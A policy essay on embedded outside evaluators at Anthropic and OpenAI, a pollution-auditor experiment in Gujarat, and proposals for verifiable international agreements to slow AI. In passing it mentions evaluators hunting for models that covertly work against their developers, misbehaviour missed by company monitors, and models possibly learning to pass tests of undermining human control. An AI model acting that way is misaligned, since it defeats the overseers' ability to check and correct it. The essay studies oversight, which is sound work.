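Amodei's September plan for pacing starts with outside evaluators working inside the companies, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". A company that slows down can't see whether its rivals have done the same, and most of the public wouldn't take any company's word for it. An evaluator trusted by both rivals and the public would help with both problems. By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let evaluators in, although no law required it.

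### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and less freedom to publish.

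OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, a safety lab, is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that the company's monitors missed. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mostly help OpenAI's researchers.

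| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| For how long | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
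| What the company can keep out of a report | Confidential information | Confidential information, and employees' statements that it won't confirm | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models |

In September, Altman had promised "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but reaches the same conclusion.

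The evaluators won the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish a list of its requests, including those OpenAI turned down. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

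METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, though the companies give them computing power or free access to models. METR relies mainly on donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier developers.

The companies decide whether these arrangements continue. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a fixed time, although OpenAI has told Transluce that it intends a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic provides access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

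### The first findings from inside Anthropic

METR began working in Anthropic's offices on August 12. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

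METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

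Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called that a trade-off. Gene therapy researchers' reports to the FDA were also confidential, but in this case elected legislators were among those who couldn't see the evidence.

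So this kind of monitoring shifts the need for trust from the company to the evaluator. That is still an improvement if the evaluator has more reason to be honest, and METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an evaluator inside the company, outsiders would not have known that the two versions differed.

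Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts to regulate AI more than any other option in the poll, but they were rating independent experts in general, and most of them have probably never heard of METR. Those who have can read its conclusion but not most of its reasons, which are redacted. People who already distrust Anthropic may take the redactions as a sign that the company has something to hide.

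Rival companies would also need more than a general verdict before they agreed to slow down. Suppose several developers had agreed to improve their models no faster than 1.5 times the old rate. METR's central estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores was 1.9 times, which would break the agreement, but other ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An accused company could choose an analysis that cleared it, and its rivals couldn't dispute the result because the company had redacted the evidence to keep it from them. A rule about something easier to count would suit an evaluator better. For example, a METR employee with access to Anthropic's systems could check the date to see whether the company had kept to its 14-day wait before using a new model for research.

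### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to set up audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative over two years with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

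Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, which are fine dust and soot, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful in the reformed one, which suggests they already knew how to measure pollution.

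Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Gujarat later adopted random assignment in its rules.

An example with invented numbers shows why the old system failed. Suppose an auditor earns 10 a year from a plant and expects to keep the client for five years. If honestly reporting a violation carries an 80% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor 40 on average. If the regulator catches one false report in twenty and the penalty is 100, a false report costs only 5 on average. When someone other than the plant assigns and pays the auditor, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, so even a small chance of being caught makes honesty the better choice financially.

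The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also took place in one state, where the regulator could shut plants down.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. METR and Transluce depend on the companies for access, though not for fees. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it assesses. METR seems to meet the financial criterion, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It is harder to see how any embedded evaluator could meet the operational one, since the company provides the desk, the laptop and the data.

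Under Illinois's new law, developers will hire their own auditors from 2028, which is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat. A state agency could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. The standards body that Hassabis proposed could do the same if companies had no say in who assessed them. Random assignment works only if there are enough evaluators to choose from.

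The repeat measurements will be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with the legal limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is not yet a settled way to measure whether an AI model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, and that companies should publish the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and work out standards.

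Companies will resist publishing what their rivals could use, but a second evaluator with the same access could privately do some of the checking that publication would allow. METR and Apollo are both due to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's models, so if one finds a serious problem that the other should have seen, outsiders will learn something about the quality of their work. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

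### Dependence, scarce staff and no power to stop a release

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No," partly because of social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to step aside. Mowshowitz had a related doubt about Goodfire, whose work looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

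METR's record is the best evidence against the worry that evaluators will soften their findings to keep their access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review saying that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research had not adequately supported its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR disagreed with the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator hoping to be invited back would have had reason to leave that out. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point both times it mattered for the company's business, so we don't yet know what would happen if it concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep.

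Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. METR lists 25 technical staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now want them. Paying industry salaries, as INPO did, would help. But AI companies most want to hire the people who can evaluate a frontier model, and training more of them takes time.

Outside evaluators have no power to stop a company, and no evaluator can fix that alone. The public could come to believe that evaluators are preventing disaster when they can only write reports, which is the false security that Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which evaluators can also approach directly about a dispute. This gives evaluators a route to the board, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. INPO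 also kept its grades from the public, but an insurer and a regulator could act on bad results.

Publishing evaluations still puts some pressure on companies, because investors, legislators and employees read the reports. But the reports cover the wrong models and come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Yet Transluce may publish nothing about the internal-only model it examines. METR's doubts about Anthropic's July 15 models did not appear until November 5, so only Anthropic employees could have acted on any real danger in July.

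## Proposals for an international agreement to slow AI

An evaluator working inside Anthropic can't see what a developer in Beijing is training. Even if every American company slowed down and proved it, China would still need a reason to do the same. Campaigners, companies and researchers have therefore proposed agreements between governments. Most of these proposals depend on the United States and China, whose governments distrust each other. The American government would also have to persuade a public that doubts its officials.

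### What has been proposed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signers ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition would keep the ban in place for as long as the public withheld its support. The statement doesn't specify which countries' publics would count, who would impose the ban or how anyone would detect a breach.

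OpenAI made its first proposal of 2026 on June 8, a few days after Anthropic offered to slow down if others did. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organization should eventually coordinate the leading AI efforts and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The proposal fills one paragraph and gives the organization no power to inspect anyone, although Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, made it sound like an inspectorate.

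In July, Altman suggested a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum could withhold AI from those that broke the rules, much as medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. That would put little pressure on China, which has capable developers of its own. In September, Lehane wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that countries need compatible standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane thought the United States must first set credible standards at home, but did not explain how countries would check one another.

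Amodei's September plan leaves authoritarian governments until last, although he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. On verification, its outline mentions only "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance" and does not specify who would inspect a Chinese data center. In November he described the last step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. The controls make a slowdown less risky for the United States because they make it harder for China to catch up. They also give Chinese negotiators a reason to suspect that the aim is to keep their country behind.

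Researchers wrote the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave current AI applications alone. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust one another.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What would slow or stop | How anyone would check |
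|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not stated | Development of superintelligence | Not stated |
| *An International Agreement*, November 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Tracking AI chips |
| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | Governments, experts and leading developers | Frontier development, when needed | Not stated |
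| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Democracies, then China | The rate of progress | Evaluators inside companies, with China still to be worked out |

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than these proposals call for. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel requires little trust, since each side decides what to report. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

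### Could one country check another?

Chips are the easiest thing to check. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could start from its production records. If a country hid 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the point at which California's SB 53 starts to apply to a model. With 100,000 hidden chips, it would take 29 days. Inspectors could therefore miss a small stock of chips and still have months to discover the training run.

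This gets harder as better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The 2025 proposal would restrict dangerous research partly for that reason, but a small experiment is much easier to hide than a data center.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, concluded that governments that made a serious effort could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years. One method combines special monitoring hardware in data centers with a jointly checked facility that could run tests without exposing either side's secrets. The report found the prospects much worse for verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

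Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, studied how the nuclear powers checked one another and similarly concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those arms control inspectors had managed. Speed would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The World Trade Organization ruled on Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified products two years after approvals had restarted, and a body that slow could not restrain an AI race that changes every few months.

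### Negotiating abroad and at home

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce has to win approval at home. In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared a negotiator to someone playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with legislators, parties and interest groups from the negotiator's own country. He called the set of agreements that the domestic side would approve a "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

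Suppose a treaty lets foreign inspectors into data centers, and a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much they may see. The US Senate distrusts China and demands at least 6. China's leaders fear spying and will accept at most 8. Any treaty from 6 to 8 could pass in both countries, and negotiators who choose the midpoint would settle on 7.

If American distrust grows and the Senate demands a strictness of at least 7.5, the range of treaties both sides would accept shrinks to between 7.5 and 8, and splitting the difference gives 7.75. The American negotiator gets a stricter treaty because both sides know the Senate would reject a looser one. If the Senate demands 9, no treaty is possible. Moderate distrust at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator's position, but a little more can make agreement impossible.

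But the same inspectors would also visit American data centers. Voters who distrust foreign inspectors, or the officials who let them in, might accept no more than 7. Once the Senate's minimum rises to 7.5, no treaty could pass in the United States, even if China agreed to everything. Distrust of the AI companies, by contrast, makes people more willing to have those companies inspected.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. President Carter signed the SALT II arms control treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can abandon it. President Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal this way in 2015, and President Trump left it in 2018.

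Putnam also thought that dictatorships bargain at a disadvantage in one respect, because their diplomats can't plausibly claim that voters or legislators would reject a deal. China's leaders may have strong reasons of their own to refuse foreign inspectors, but it will be harder for them than for elected leaders to blame public opposition.

### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Chinese people appear to be far more positive about AI than Americans. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) uses data from the polling company Ipsos to compare how many people in more than 30 countries agreed with eight statements about AI in 2025. Agreement was very high in China and Indonesia and consistently among the lowest in Japan. The previous year's edition, also using Ipsos data, reported that 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared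 with 39% in the United States.

These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but they are hard to interpret. The statements cover nervousness about AI as well as trust and excitement, so if Japanese respondents agreed less with nearly all of them, some may be reluctant to agree with any statement a pollster reads them. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population.

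People in China may also be careful about what they tell pollsters. In a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which people say how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones, and researchers compare lists with and without the sensitive item. A question about AI products is less sensitive, but the government promotes AI heavily, so some caution may affect those answers too.

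People can be enthusiastic about AI products and still support rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies predicted whether people agreed. Whether they thought AI was risky mattered more, so distrust alone may not create demand for an agreement.

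The survey also included an experiment in which respondents repeatedly chose between two hypothetical sets of rules. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose rules that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that favored innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong.

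Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules, but in the two countries that matter most, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. The preference for safety in China was also not statistically significant. Still, people across the sample rated even the options they liked less above the midpoint of the scale, so a preference for national rules does not amount to rejecting a treaty.

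### Whom Americans would trust to run it

American opinion on international control of AI depends on the question. In March and April 2025, the RAND Corporation surveyed 2,000 adults from its nationally representative panel. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. On the same scale, 72% gave at least a 6 to the importance of American leadership in AI, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly.

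RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose one of the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among those who picked another option, more than half chose a partnership.

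Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" answers as no opinion. Some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list, which would be a much worse sign for any new institution. The question was also about who should run AI systems, and a person might want an international body to inspect data centers without wanting it to operate the models. A "multinational partnership" also would not have to include China. When Navigator asked who should regulate AI, an international body did no better than the AI companies.

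In the RAND data, people's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23% for each extra point they gave to the importance of monitoring, after controlling for age, income, sex and views on China. Someone who gave monitoring a 10 had nearly three times the odds of someone who gave it a 5. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership instead raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. Campaigners who want an international agreement could lose support for it by emphasizing the Chinese threat.

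### The nuclear freeze campaign

Americans have campaigned before for a halt that depended on a distrusted rival. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it.

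In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze by the United States and the Soviet Union, but a large majority opposed it when asked to suppose that either side could cheat without being caught. This was a serious objection because satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see what a factory was making. Polls about pausing AI seldom mention cheating, and the support they find could fall as sharply if they did.

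Congress never adopted the nuclear freeze. The House passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected the idea that October. But Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the movement still changed policy by pushing the Reagan administration to negotiate. He studied American arms control from Eisenhower to Reagan and found that protest could influence policy through voters, members of Congress who took up the cause, and officials who already wanted talks.

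Reagan came to office hostile to existing arms control agreements, and his administration was in no hurry to begin talks on long-range nuclear weapons. Senators introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982, Reagan announced his own proposal in May, and talks opened in June. Given this timing, distrust of his handling of nuclear weapons seems to have made negotiating politically useful.

Opening talks is much easier than reaching an agreement. Reagan's first proposal demanded deep cuts in the land-based missiles the Soviet Union relied on most, and the Soviets left the negotiations at the end of 1983. Just as a company can adopt a modest safety measure to prevent a law, a president can open talks to weaken a protest movement. The US–China dialogue on AI could have the same effect.

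Reagan's defenders argue that the Soviets made concessions because the United States built and deployed new missiles, and that the freeze campaigners wanted would have removed the Soviets' reason to bargain. After the American deployment, the two countries agreed in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles. But Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, so it's hard to say how much credit the American missiles deserve. This doesn't affect Knopf's claim, which is about the decision to negotiate, not the treaty that came years later.

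The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty addressed the fear of cheating through inspections. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's long record of warning about the Soviet Union probably helped, since few voters suspected him of being too trusting. A president known for distrusting China might similarly win approval for an AI treaty more easily.

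Another objection to public pressure is that it acts on only one side. In June 1982 a few Soviet citizens founded an independent peace organization, the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, and the authorities harassed and arrested its members. Campaigners for an AI pause can protest in San Francisco or London but would have great difficulty doing so in Beijing. If American voters pressed only for a quick agreement, Chinese negotiators could wait for better terms. But the 1982 poll suggests that voters would also press for verification, since most respondents rejected a freeze that allowed undetected cheating. An American negotiator could therefore truthfully tell China that a treaty without inspections would fail in the Senate.
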